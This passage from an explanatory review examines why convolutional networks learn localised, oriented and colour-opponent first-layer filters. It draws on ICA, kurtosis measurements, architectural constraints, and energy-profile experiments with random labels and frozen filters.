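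Bell and Sejnowski used a variant that passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy, or overall unpredictability, of the results, instead of measuring kurtosis directly. They note that this works as a form of ICA if the sources are sparse. They trained it on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs with trees and leaves, and obtained 144 filters, most of them localised and oriented. The excess kurtosis shows how these filters compare with two other sets that also remove all the correlations.

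| Filters | Appearance | Mean excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Gratings across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetric whitening | Spots one pixel wide with a surround | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Localised, mostly striped | 10.04 |

Many of Bell and Sejnowski's independent components were very thin edge detectors, whereas Olshausen and Field had found filters in a range of sizes. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their method on Olshausen's photographs, which had been prepared differently and had less fine detail, they obtained Gabor-like basis functions of several sizes. The statistics of photographs favour localised stripes, but how fine the stripes are depends partly on how the images are processed before learning.

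*Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a third kind of model, a network that learns which patches are probable. Its 196 filters for whitened patches look fairly similar to those from ICA.

None of these three methods uses labels, later layers or filters that slide across an image. Gabor-like filters can therefore arise without a convolutional architecture, although such an architecture might also produce them on its own.

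### How much do striped filters gain?

Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, found that striped filters describe photographs only slightly better than randomly chosen whitening filters, which have no regular shape. They compared the random filters with ICA, which learns striped filters, on about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels. They measured redundancy, the total statistical dependence between the outputs. Random whitening removed most of the redundancy that any of these linear methods could remove. ICA removed only 3.20% more for colour images and 2.39% more for grey ones. The advantage stayed at about 3% for larger patches.

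They also compared ICA with a much simpler statistical model of photographs. The simpler model has two adjustable parameters and depends only on a patch's overall contrast after whitening, so the shape of the filters makes no difference to it. For grey images, its average error was 1.65 bits per dimension, compared with 1.85 for ICA. Variation in contrast between patches therefore seems to be one of the strongest regularities left after whitening. A high-contrast patch tends to drive many filters strongly at once, so no choice of linear filters can remove the resulting dependence between their outputs.

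Variation in contrast probably also explains why the principal components in Bell and Sejnowski's table have an excess kurtosis well above zero. If an output is Gaussian among patches of equal contrast, variation in contrast gives it more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian has overall. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets? (2026)* reports that mixtures of this type describe the outputs of AlexNet's first-layer filters better than a Gaussian or other standard distributions. The images included everyday photographs, satellite pictures and synthetic brain scans, and the mixtures also fitted the strengths of plain gratings. Sparse outputs alone are therefore not a sign of Gabor-like filters, and comparing kurtosis between filters is more informative than checking that it is positive.

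The small gain is consistent with the results of sparse coding and ICA, because an optimisation method can reliably find the best filters even if they are only slightly better than the alternatives. But such a small gain does weaken the argument that a visual system needs striped filters to represent images efficiently. Eichhorn and colleagues even found that principal components reconstructed patches from a limited number of bits better than ICA did. A network that classifies photographs has a different goal, and striped filters could help it find object boundaries even if they save few bits.

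### Kurtosis during network training

Sparse coding and ICA include sparseness or independence in their objectives, whereas a classification network is trained only to predict labels. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) looked for signs that such a network still learns the same kind of structure. At intervals during the training of three convolutional networks on ImageNet, they applied the first-layer filters to patches from the photographs and averaged the excess kurtosis of the outputs.

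The average was near zero early in training, when the weights were still close to their random starting values. It rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps in all three networks and then levelled off. Snapshots show that AlexNet's filters took on rough Gabor-like shapes during the rise and became sharper over the rest of training. Ricci and colleagues also ran ICA on 100,000 ImageNet patches, and the resulting filters resemble AlexNet's much more than the principal components of the same patches do.

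They then asked how many examples a learning method needs to find a non-Gaussian direction. To answer this mathematically, they used artificial d-dimensional data that are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where the data contain a random +1 or −1 plus noise. Whitening gives this direction the same variance as all the others, so PCA can't find it.

Finding the hidden direction is hard mainly at the start. In 100 dimensions, a random filter typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with the hidden direction, where 1 is a perfect match. For whitened data of this type, the useful signal in the objective grows with the fourth power of the overlap, so it starts at about 0.0001 of its full strength. A method needs many examples to detect such a weak signal above the noise.

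Ricci and colleagues compared FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch of examples. The numbers for d = 100 leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Method | Examples needed | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| FastICA, to find the direction in one step | d⁴ | 100,000,000 |
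| Stochastic gradient descent | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed objective | d² | 10,000 |

Smoothing averages the objective over filters far from the current one, which makes the faint signal easier to detect. This reduces the number of samples needed to the order of d², the theoretical limit for efficient methods, but only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data, as excess kurtosis does here.

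On ImageNet patches, FastICA made no progress with 2d examples but began to find a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer than the d⁴ that the theory predicts. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-Gaussian structure of photographs, although their estimates of its strength depended heavily on patch size. If they are right, this would help explain why networks develop these filters early in training.

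The match between kurtosis and filter shape is still a correlation. Any process that produces small edge filters will raise the kurtosis of their outputs, whether or not non-Gaussian structure drives the process. The mathematical results do not establish causation, because they concern a single filter trained explicitly to find non-Gaussian outputs, while AlexNet trains 96 filters together with all its later layers to predict labels. The artificial data also have no spatial layout, so the hidden direction has no position or orientation. According to Ricci and colleagues, finding a model of artificial data from which localised, oriented filters can be learned is an open challenge.

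The inputs also differ. ICA receives whitened data, while AlexNet receives ordinary pixel values, in which coarse patterns dominate. This does not establish how far a trained network itself evens out the imbalance between coarse and fine patterns.

### Colour

The red, green and blue values of a pixel are strongly correlated because bright light raises all three. If, for illustration, each channel has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the principal components are a brightness direction and two colour-difference directions.

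| Direction | Formula | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (R + G + B)/√3 | 2.8 |
| Red against blue | (R − B)/√2 | 0.1 |
| Green against red and blue | (2G − R − B)/√6 | 0.1 |

Brightness accounts for 93% of the total variance. The two colour-difference directions have equal variances in this example, so any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would serve equally well. In real photographs the correlations are not all equal, so PCA gives a specific pair. Eichhorn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which PCA on the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor gave brightness, red-green and blue-yellow channels.

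The separation of colour from brightness has a simpler explanation than the shape of the striped filters, because pairwise correlations are enough to produce it. For example, Eichhorn and colleagues' principal components and independent components both compare opposite colours, but only the independent components are localised and oriented.

Independent component analysis of colour images gives the same separation. Hoyer and Hyvarinen (2000), in *Independent component analysis applied to feature extraction from colour and stereo images*, obtained separate features for bright against dark, red against green, and blue against yellow. *Color Opponency Constitutes a Sparse Representation for the Chromatic Structure* also reports brightness edges and two colour directions, but its directions are blue-yellow and red-blue. The colour pairs evidently depend on the images and on how the researchers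 encode colour, which fits the variety of colour pairs in trained networks' filters.

ICA does not fully explain why so many colour filters in networks are soft blobs. The colour-opponent components that Eichhorn and colleagues found were oriented, like small coloured edges. But their method used whitened data, which gives faint patterns the same variance as strong ones. In ordinary pixel values, fine colour detail is very faint. If colour and brightness both follow the 1/f² rule and have the illustrative variances of 0.1 and 2.8, colour has 1/28 of the power of brightness at every frequency. Colour stripes that repeat every 16 pixels then have only about as much power as brightness stripes that repeat every 3. A network trained on ordinary pixel values would therefore easily learn only the coarsest colour patterns.

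The contrast is probably greater in real photographs. Shadows, folds and surface texture change brightness over short distances while the colour of the surface stays much the same. Many JPEG files also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which removes fine colour detail before a network receives the image. Both could plausibly explain why colour filters are coarse, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies the colour detail in the training images.

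Filter size also matters. An AlexNet filter is 11 pixels wide, so it covers only about two thirds of a cycle of colour stripes that repeat every 16 pixels. In a window this small, a coarse colour pattern looks like a blob or a gradual change from one colour to its opposite.

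## What does the convolutional architecture contribute?

Edges in photographs make small striped filters useful, but a network's architecture limits which filters it can learn. A convolutional layer imposes two constraints, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each filter covers only a small window, and weight sharing means that the layer uses the same weights at every position. Each constraint creates an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that comes from the architecture or training method rather than the data.

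Both constraints greatly reduce the number of weights. In a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, an 11 by 11 window has 190 × 190 = 36,100 possible positions. A convolutional layer needs 363 weights to compute a response at each one. A locally connected network, which has small windows but separate weights at each position, needs about 13 million. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a weight for every number in the image, needs about 4.3 billion for the same number of units.

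Locality prevents a filter from becoming a grating that fills the image. Because the weights are shared, training adds up the error signals from all positions, so a filter has to be useful across the whole image and can't specialise in, say, the sky at the top. Neither constraint restricts the pattern inside the window. All 363 weights remain free, so the architecture allows checkerboards and random patterns as well as stripes.

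Independent component analysis has no convolutional layer, but it learns one set of filters from small patches taken from many positions. Its filters are therefore limited in size and shared across positions, as they are in a convolutional layer. The size limit doesn't explain why most of the filters are smaller than the patch.

### How the constraints speed up learning

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) separated the benefits of the two constraints mathematically. In its artificial task, each image consists of k patches of d numbers, with noise over the whole image. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and the network must tell which. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the effect of the noise level.

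| Network | Small windows | Shared weights | Examples needed | For k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | At most k + d | 200 |
| Locally connected | Yes | No | At least kd | 10,000 |
| Fully connected | No | No | At least k²d | 1,000,000 |

A fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and learn the pattern separately for each one. A locally connected network has the patches built into its design but still has to learn the pattern k times, whereas a convolutional network learns it once.

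The hidden pattern can be any list of d numbers with a fixed overall size, so these guarantees are the same for a random pattern as for a striped one. The constraints make it easier to learn whatever local pattern the data contain, but they don't favour stripes.

Weight sharing helps only if useful patterns can appear in different places. In a task from *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), the label depends on a short run of neighbouring inputs at a fixed position, and a locally connected network without weight sharing does as well as a convolutional one.

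Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, compared convolutional and locally connected networks as they learned to imitate a fixed convolutional network. When the inputs at its P positions were uncorrelated, the locally connected network went through exactly the same stages and reached the same result, but needed P times as many training steps. Positions in photographs are correlated, and they found that correlation can reduce the advantage of weight sharing. With the learning rate tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network did better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

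*On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) shows that small windows help a network generalise to new examples but limit what it can express, because of the same trade-off between position and frequency that applies to Gabor functions. A filter three pixels wide cannot single out a narrow range of frequencies, whatever its weights.

### The argument from eigenfunctions

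Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that the architecture also explains the shape of the filters. Their argument uses complex exponentials, which are a compact way to write gratings:

e^(iux) = cos(ux) + i sin(ux)

An eigenfunction of an operation is a function that the operation only multiplies by a constant. Convolving a complex exponential with any filter h gives

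∫ e^(iu(x − a)) h(a) da = e^(iux) · ∫ e^(−iua) h(a) da

The integral on the right doesn't depend on the position x, so it is a constant. Its magnitude is the factor by which the contrast changes, and its angle is the phase shift. For the vertical-edge filter and stripes that repeat every four pixels, the constant is 8i, so the filter multiplies the contrast by 8, as in the earlier example, and shifts the stripes by a quarter of a cycle.

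The argument then runs as follows:

1. Complex exponentials are the eigenfunctions of convolution, and any image is a sum of them. They therefore provide a natural set of building blocks for describing what a convolution does.
2. An exponential has no position. To describe an image locally, one has to multiply the exponential by a window that is highest in the centre and falls off symmetrically.
3. Used as a filter, this product passes gratings close to the exponential's frequency and orientation and suppresses the rest, which makes it an oriented band-pass filter. With a Gaussian window, it is a Gabor function.
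4. Such filters can represent any input while preserving information about position, so training a convolutional network leads to them.

Hadji and Wildes conclude that the convolutional design "constrains and even defines the filters that they learn", whatever the input or the training method. If they are right, Gabor-like filters should appear in every convolutional layer and in networks trained on noise.

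### What the argument leaves out

The first three steps are standard mathematics, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Exponentials are eigenfunctions of convolution with every filter, even one filled with random numbers. The eigenfunctions are inputs that keep their shape under convolution, and they don't restrict the filter's weights.

The windowed exponentials are not eigenfunctions either, because filtering generally changes the shape of a Gabor function.

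Many sets of filters can represent any input, so this ability alone doesn't explain why networks learn Gabor-like ones. Nine filters that each copy a different pixel represent every 3 by 3 patch perfectly, and nine random filters almost certainly do too. A network can also classify photographs without preserving everything in them.

The architecture confines each filter to a square, but it doesn't make the stripes fade toward the edges as they do in a Gabor filter. An 11 by 11 filter could equally well have stripes that stay at full strength up to its border, so the fading must come from the data or the training.

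The argument also does not explain colour. A first-layer filter slides across the image but not across the three colour channels, and the layer adds the channels' contributions together. The eigenfunctions of convolution therefore give no reason for a filter to have opposite signs in red and blue. A Gaussian window with a frequency of zero gives a soft blob, but that blob could equally well be grey.

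*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) does derive the shape of the weights. It proves that, for certain networks with complex-valued weights, the weights must be gratings if shifting the input never changes the output. (Whatever a shift pushes off one side of the image re-enters on the other.) This condition on the output rules out other solutions, which the eigenfunction property alone does not do. The gratings cover the whole input, though, so the theorem explains why Gabor filters contain waves but not why those waves are localised.

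### How strong are the fits?

Hadji and Wildes tested their prediction on trained versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. They fitted the windowed wave to every filter in every convolutional layer by adjusting three numbers, two that together set the wave's frequency and orientation and one that set the window's width. They measured the misfit by the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference between the learned and fitted weights.

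| AlexNet layer | Median RMS error | 95% of errors are under |
|---|---|---|
| First | Under 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Each later layer | Under 0.02 | 0.04 |

ResNet-50 and VGG16 had larger errors in the first layer, especially VGG16, and errors similar to AlexNet's in later layers.

An RMS error is hard to interpret without knowing the typical size of the weights, and Hadji and Wildes do not report dividing the error by that size. If a filter's weights have a typical size of 0.1, an error of 0.04 means that the fit accounts for 84% of their squared size. If the typical size is 0.05, the same error means that the fit accounts for only 36%. AlexNet's designers drew its starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. A pattern that is almost zero everywhere would match those untrained weights with an error of about 0.01, which would look like an excellent fit.

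To put the errors in perspective, Hadji and Wildes added noise to a perfect windowed wave and found that noise of about 6% of the range of its values gave an error of 0.04. But that 6% is relative to the perfect wave's values, so an error of 0.04 is proportionally larger for a learned filter with smaller weights.

Differences in weight magnitude could also produce the pattern across layers and networks. A filter with more weights usually has smaller ones. First-layer filters have 363 weights in AlexNet, 147 in ResNet-50 and 27 in VGG16, and the errors increase in that order. Hadji and Wildes suggest that window size might be responsible, which could explain the differences between the first layers but not why VGG16's errors fall after its first layer, since all its filters are 3 by 3 pixels. VGG16's second-layer filters have more input channels, and therefore 576 weights each, so smaller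 weights would lower the error even if the shapes fitted no better.

For 3 by 3 filters, even a low, properly scaled error would be weak evidence, because such small patterns are easy to fit. A formula with three adjustable numbers is a stricter test than Bertoni and colleagues' formula, which has eight, but only a comparison with random filters of the same size would show how often a good match arises by chance. Hadji and Wildes report no such comparison.

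They also found that some filters fitted badly because they were almost flat or had no visible structure, and attribute these to failed learning. That may be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the architecture determines the filters independently of training.

A thesis by Frija Altarac raises another difficulty for the claim about every layer. In VGG16 and ResNet-50, Altarac found that early filters mostly have one positive and one negative side, like an edge detector, whereas deeper ones are increasingly symmetrical and tend to spread a signal out. A filter that mainly spreads or blurs its input passes the coarsest patterns, including flat patches, so it is not a band-pass filter. Symmetry alone would not rule out a Gabor function, which can be symmetrical if it has a bright stripe in the centre.

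The fits support the claim that many learned filters, at least the large first-layer ones in AlexNet, resemble windowed waves. They can't show that the architecture is the reason, because all three networks were trained on photographs, and edges in the photographs would produce the same result.

### Training without photographs

Hadji and Wildes's best evidence against an explanation based on images is a much older simulation. In the three-paper series *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, Linsker (1986) modelled how cells in the visual system might develop. The network has several layers, and its weights are set by a Hebb-type rule, which strengthens connections between cells whose activity is correlated. The first paper describes cells with a centre and surround of opposite sign. In the second, cells in a later layer become selective for orientation, even though the system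 receives no visual input and the rules specify no preferred orientation. According to *Can Simple Cells Learn Curves?*, the input was purely random noise.

This result shows that oriented filters don't require photographs. Linsker's network has local connections but no weight sharing, so Hadji and Wildes are only partly right to describe it as convolutional. In the third paper, Linsker describes the connections as local and initially random. That paper is about orientation columns, which are groups of cells that prefer similar orientations, and the preferred orientation differs from place to place. If the layer shared weights, each filter would have the same orientation everywhere.

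The architecture also makes the signals reaching later layers correlated, even when the network's input is pure noise, because neighbouring cells have overlapping local connections. If two neighbouring cells each add up ten independent random inputs and share eight of them, their outputs have a correlation of 0.8. A learning rule that rewards correlation can build on this structure.

That mechanism can't explain AlexNet's first layer, which acts directly on the pixels and has no earlier layer to create correlations. AlexNet also uses a different learning rule, gradient descent, which reduces the error in predicting the labels. Linsker's result makes it plausible that architecture and a learning rule can produce orientation selectivity on their own, but Linsker didn't test a convolutional network trained by gradient descent.

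Animals receive structured input before birth from retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small vision transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. The networks learned, without labels, to produce similar representations for images less than a third of a second apart. When the researchers then presented lines at ten orientations, lines at similar angles produced similar responses in the early layers after training, but not before.

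Pandey and colleagues count this as learning without built-in spatial assumptions, because they used no convolutional layer to divide the image into patches. But vision transformers normally apply the same weights to every patch, and if theirs did too, its first step still had small windows and shared weights. Pandey and colleagues also measured similarities between responses rather than the shapes of filters, so the result doesn't show that the filters were Gabor-like.

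The active regions in retinal waves have boundaries that move across the retina, so the waves aren't noise. Pandey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which convolutional networks and independent component analysis developed edge-selective features from simulated waves. These findings suggest that input with moving or stationary edges is enough for such features to develop, even if it doesn't look like a photograph. They don't support the claim that the input is irrelevant.

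### Localised filters without convolution

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed the architectural constraints and kept the structure in the data. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish two classes of artificial 28-by-28-pixel images, one with coarser blotches than the other. They made each image by generating smooth Gaussian noise and passing each pixel through a function that pushes its value towards one of two extremes, which turns gradual changes into sharp edges. In both classes, the image statistics were the same at every position.

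It did so with more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its units developed weights that were large in only one small region. They measured this concentration with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one of the 784 weights is non-zero, and 1/784 if all are equally large. It rose during training for the localised units and stayed low for the others, which became combinations of a few fine gratings.

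As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became localised. The architecture and pairwise correlations were identical, so the difference must come from the higher-order structure of the images.

In further experiments, the localised units spread out to cover the whole input, with similar shapes at different positions, so the network had learned an approximate version of weight sharing. A convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned filters of much the same shape, which remained stable when Ingrosso and Goldt varied the filter size from 9 to 59 pixels. In this task, the data determined how far each filter extended, as long as the window was large enough to hold it. This is direct evidence against the idea that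 the window of a convolutional layer makes the filters fade towards the border.

The experiment explains localisation but not stripes. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) analysed the same type of model in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* and found no selectivity for orientation or phase. They also showed that non-Gaussian data are not always enough to produce localisation. For a single unit, the result depends on the distribution of each pixel's values. If the values cluster near two extremes, their excess kurtosis is negative and the weights become localised. If the excess kurtosis is strongly positive, the weights become waves that cover the whole input.

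Even very non-Gaussian images can produce waves. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a unit learns a wave rather than a localised filter when trained on data such as Gaussian noise whose overall contrast varies from image to image. Variation in contrast is one of the strongest regularities in whitened photographs, but this result suggests that it would not produce small filters.

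It is uncertain how well the model applies to photographs. As the units in Ingrosso and Goldt's network became localised, the excess kurtosis of their outputs fell below zero, but in AlexNet, Ricci and colleagues saw it rise well above zero as the filters formed. Independent component analysis also differs from the model, because it found localised filters in artificial data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. The artificial task shows that data can produce localised filters without convolution, but networks trained on photographs may learn them by a different mechanism.

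Ingrosso and Goldt also point out that fully connected networks do not develop this structure when they learn to classify ordinary images, unless researchers add techniques such as removing weights during training. One likely reason is a shortage of data. Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels in one experiment, or 100,000 per pixel. ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs, which is fewer than nine per input value at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. A convolutional layer can learn from so few photographs because each one supplies thousands of windows for the same small filter.

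## How does training produce these filters, and does the task require them?

Photographs contain edges, and the architecture applies the same small filters across the whole image, but gradient descent still has to turn the filters' random weights into stripes and colour blobs. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested whether it does so simply because such filters help a network recognise objects. They rejected that explanation for one property of the first layer, the combined sensitivity of its filters to coarse and fine patterns.

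### The energy profile

Since two first layers can do the same job without looking alike, Chowers and Weiss compare whole sets of filters. They compute the principal components of patches from the training images, which run roughly from coarse patterns to fine ones, and measure how strongly the filters respond to each. For K filters w and a principal component uᵢ, the energy profile e is given by

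eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the filters. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so its patches have 27 principal components and the profile is a list of 27 numbers.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the components were the sum (p + q)/√2 and the difference (p − q)/√2. If one filter copies p and the other copies q, the profile is flat, at 0.71 for both components. If both filters compute p − q, the profile is 0 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference.

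The correlation between two profiles measures their similarity. The table gives the results for VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories) and CelebA (a set of face photographs).

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
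| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The trained filters are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and respond weakly to the coarsest and finest patterns. Random filters are about equally sensitive to all frequencies, so the profile before training is almost flat. Its correlation with any other profile depends on small random bumps, which makes the last row less informative than it looks. The change from a flat to a peaked profile is better evidence that training altered the filters.

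### Random filters and random labels

Intermediate frequencies plausibly help with recognition because fine patterns are often noise and the coarsest ones often depend on the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. If recognition depends on this sensitivity profile, a network that cannot have it should do worse.

Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. The deep networks reached almost the same training and test loss and accuracy as networks with every layer trained. The gap shrank as depth increased, so later layers apparently compensate for the random filters.

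This result seems to contradict Yosinski and colleagues, whose AlexNet-like network lost accuracy quickly when its first layers kept random weights. Filter size may explain the difference. VGG11 applies 64 filters to windows of 27 numbers, and 64 random filters almost certainly preserve everything in such a window. AlexNet applies 96 filters to windows of 363 numbers, so the responses at one position can't preserve the whole window, and later layers would have to recover the rest from overlapping windows. A result for 3 by 3 filters therefore doesn't establish that a network could do without large striped filters.

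*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) went further and froze the random spatial filters in every layer of several standard networks. Some networks still performed well, helped by 1 by 1 convolutions placed after the frozen filters. A 1 by 1 convolution computes weighted sums of the channels at each position, so it combines the random filters into new ones. Nine random 3 by 3 filters are almost always enough to build any 3 by 3 filter, including the vertical-edge filter. Such a network can therefore still learn striped filters through the weights of its 1 by 1 convolutions. A deep VGG network could do something similar in its second layer, although the non-linear step between the layers makes the recombination less exact.

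The shape of the filters matters more when a network has few of them. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) tested networks with only 16 fixed filters to combine and found that edge filters worked better than random ones.

In the second test, Chowers and Weiss gave each training image a random label, so the network could only memorise the answers. No filter could help it recognise categories, because the labels didn't correspond to any, yet VGG11 learned nearly the same profile as with the true labels. The correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA.

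A network must still tell images apart to memorise them, and intermediate frequencies might help with that. The random-label result is therefore stronger evidence against the explanation that these filters are learned because they help recognise object categories than against the broader explanation that they are useful in some way. The results from frozen networks are evidence against the broader explanation, at least for deep networks with small filters.

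### Gradient descent in a linear network

If the labels don't determine the profile, the images and the training method are the obvious candidates. Chowers and Weiss worked out their combined effect in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The derivation makes these assumptions:

- The network is linear. It has one layer of filters, averages their responses over all positions and adds them up.
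- The starting weights are random, very small and zero on average.
- Training uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate η to reduce the mean squared error.
- Different patches from the same image are uncorrelated.
- The labels are uncorrelated with the amount of each principal component in a patch.

This network's output depends only on the average of an image's patches and the average of the filters. Every filter therefore receives the same update at every step, and it is enough to track the average filter.

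The average filter approaches its final value independently along each principal component of the patches. If the patches have variance λ² along a component, each step covers a fraction ηλ² of the remaining distance. After t steps, the filter has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ of the initial distance.

The final value is the correlation between the component and the labels, divided by λ². By assumption there is no true correlation, but a finite training set always contains small accidental ones, and their typical size is proportional to λ. Dividing λ by λ² leaves 1/λ. Apart from a common factor and a small remainder from the starting weights, the profile is then

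eᵢ = (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

In an example with three components, the learning rate is 0.1 and the variances are 1 for the coarse component, 0.1 for the intermediate one and 0.01 for the fine one.

| Steps | Coarse | Intermediate | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

After 10 steps, the filter has made substantial progress only on the coarse component, because components with higher variance are learned faster. After 100 steps, the coarse component has reached its final value, which is low. The intermediate component has a higher final value and has moved much of the way towards it, while the fine component has barely changed, so the profile peaks in the middle. For small learning rates, the peak lies at a variance of about 1.26/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps,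 or 0.13 after 100 steps. Longer training moves the peak towards finer patterns.

As training continues, the network's sensitivity to each component approaches a value inversely proportional to that component's standard deviation. The typical response, which is sensitivity times standard deviation, is then about 1 for the coarse component (1 × 1), the intermediate one (3.2 × 0.32) and the fine one (10 × 0.1). This is whitening, although the training objective doesn't require it. If training stops earlier, the network whitens only the components with high variance.

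*Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) analysed the gradient descent equations of linear convolutional networks and found that these networks use only the dominant frequencies in the data.

One of the derivation's two weak steps treats the accidental correlations as if they settled at their average size when the training set is large. But their average and spread shrink at the same rate as it grows, so for a network with one output the spread stays at about three quarters of the average. The formula therefore describes an average over many possible sets of labels, and any single linear network could deviate from it considerably.

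The assumption that patches are uncorrelated is also false for photographs, and this has a large effect. Each pixel of the average patch is an average over nearly the whole image, so the average patch is almost a flat colour. A linear network of this kind would barely respond to stripes. Real networks apply a non-linear step before averaging, so a light-to-dark edge and a dark-to-light edge don't cancel. The case for the formula therefore depends heavily on how well it fits real networks.

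### The fit to real networks

Chowers and Weiss compared the formula with the profiles of ordinary, non-linear networks trained to classify images. They kept the learning rate constant and chose the number of steps t that gave the best match. The "pairs" in the table are smaller tasks, such as telling dogs from cats.

| Training images | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of five networks | 0.90 |
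| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 |
| CelebA | 0.96 |
| Five pairs of CIFAR-10 categories | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Untrained network | 0.10 |

These are good fits for a formula with one adjustable number, but correlation is a lenient measure when both curves rise to a single peak and then fall. Because t is fitted, the formula doesn't predict where the peak will be.

They tested the prediction of partial whitening separately. The correlation between colour values 10 pixels apart is above 0.5 in photographs and almost the same between the outputs of random filters. It falls to about 0.2 between the outputs of trained filters, and perfect whitening would reduce it to 0.

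The most convincing evidence that the patch statistics play a causal role comes from an experiment that changed the images, since the earlier fits show only that the two curves are similar. Chowers and Weiss multiplied one principal component by a constant in every patch, which alters that component's variance but not its relation to the labels. VGG11's profile changed as the formula predicted from the new variance, with both true and random labels.

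A second experiment changed the labels instead. The researchers sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much of one component they contained and divided them into ten equal groups, which served as the new categories. When the categories depended on the 15th of the 27 components, the correlation between the profiles for the new labels and for random labels fell to about 0. The profile can therefore depend on the task if the labels are closely tied to particular patterns in the patches. Ordinary object categories are not closely tied to such patterns, as the correlations between labels and components were all close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet categories.

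The sorting experiment also shows a limit of the linear model. An image contains the same amount of a striped pattern whether the stripes run light-dark or dark-light, but a linear filter's response changes sign between the two. A linear network would therefore make little use of most of these artificial labels. The real network did use them, so its non-linear steps must be involved.

### Many different filters share one profile

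Replacing the two filters that copy p and q with two that compute their sum and difference leaves the profile at 0.71 for both components. Any rotation that mixes the filters (in the mathematical sense, without turning the pictures) leaves the energy profile unchanged, just as it leaves whitened data white. Mixing 64 Gabor-like filters in this way would give 64 shapeless textures with the same profile. The formula can therefore explain why a first layer prefers certain frequencies, but not why its individual filters are localised and oriented.

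The linear model doesn't produce such filters either. All its filters receive the same update, so each ends up as its own starting weights plus a pattern shared by all of them. That pattern combines the principal components with signs set by chance, so it would look like a random texture rather than a patch of stripes.

An earlier study suggests that the overall profile can be useful even when the individual shapes are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that training on random labels aligns the filters with the images' principal components, on average, if the images are Gaussian and the starting weights have no preferred direction. The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the sign of one component leaves Gaussian data unchanged, so on average training doesn't link that component to another and only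 changes how sensitive the filters are to each one. The result holds for non-linear networks of any depth. Photographs aren't Gaussian, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 the alignment was still close for both random and true labels.

Maennel and colleagues also found that sensitivity first rises with a component's variance and then falls, as in the formula. They suggest that high variance speeds up learning, but that training limits sensitivity to components with very high variance because they would otherwise dominate the others.

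Networks trained on random labels later learn new images faster, even after their weights are scaled back to their original size. To find out why, Maennel and colleagues replaced the learned filters of a small network with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters kept the learned filters' balance of frequencies but not their shapes, and they gave almost the same speed-up.

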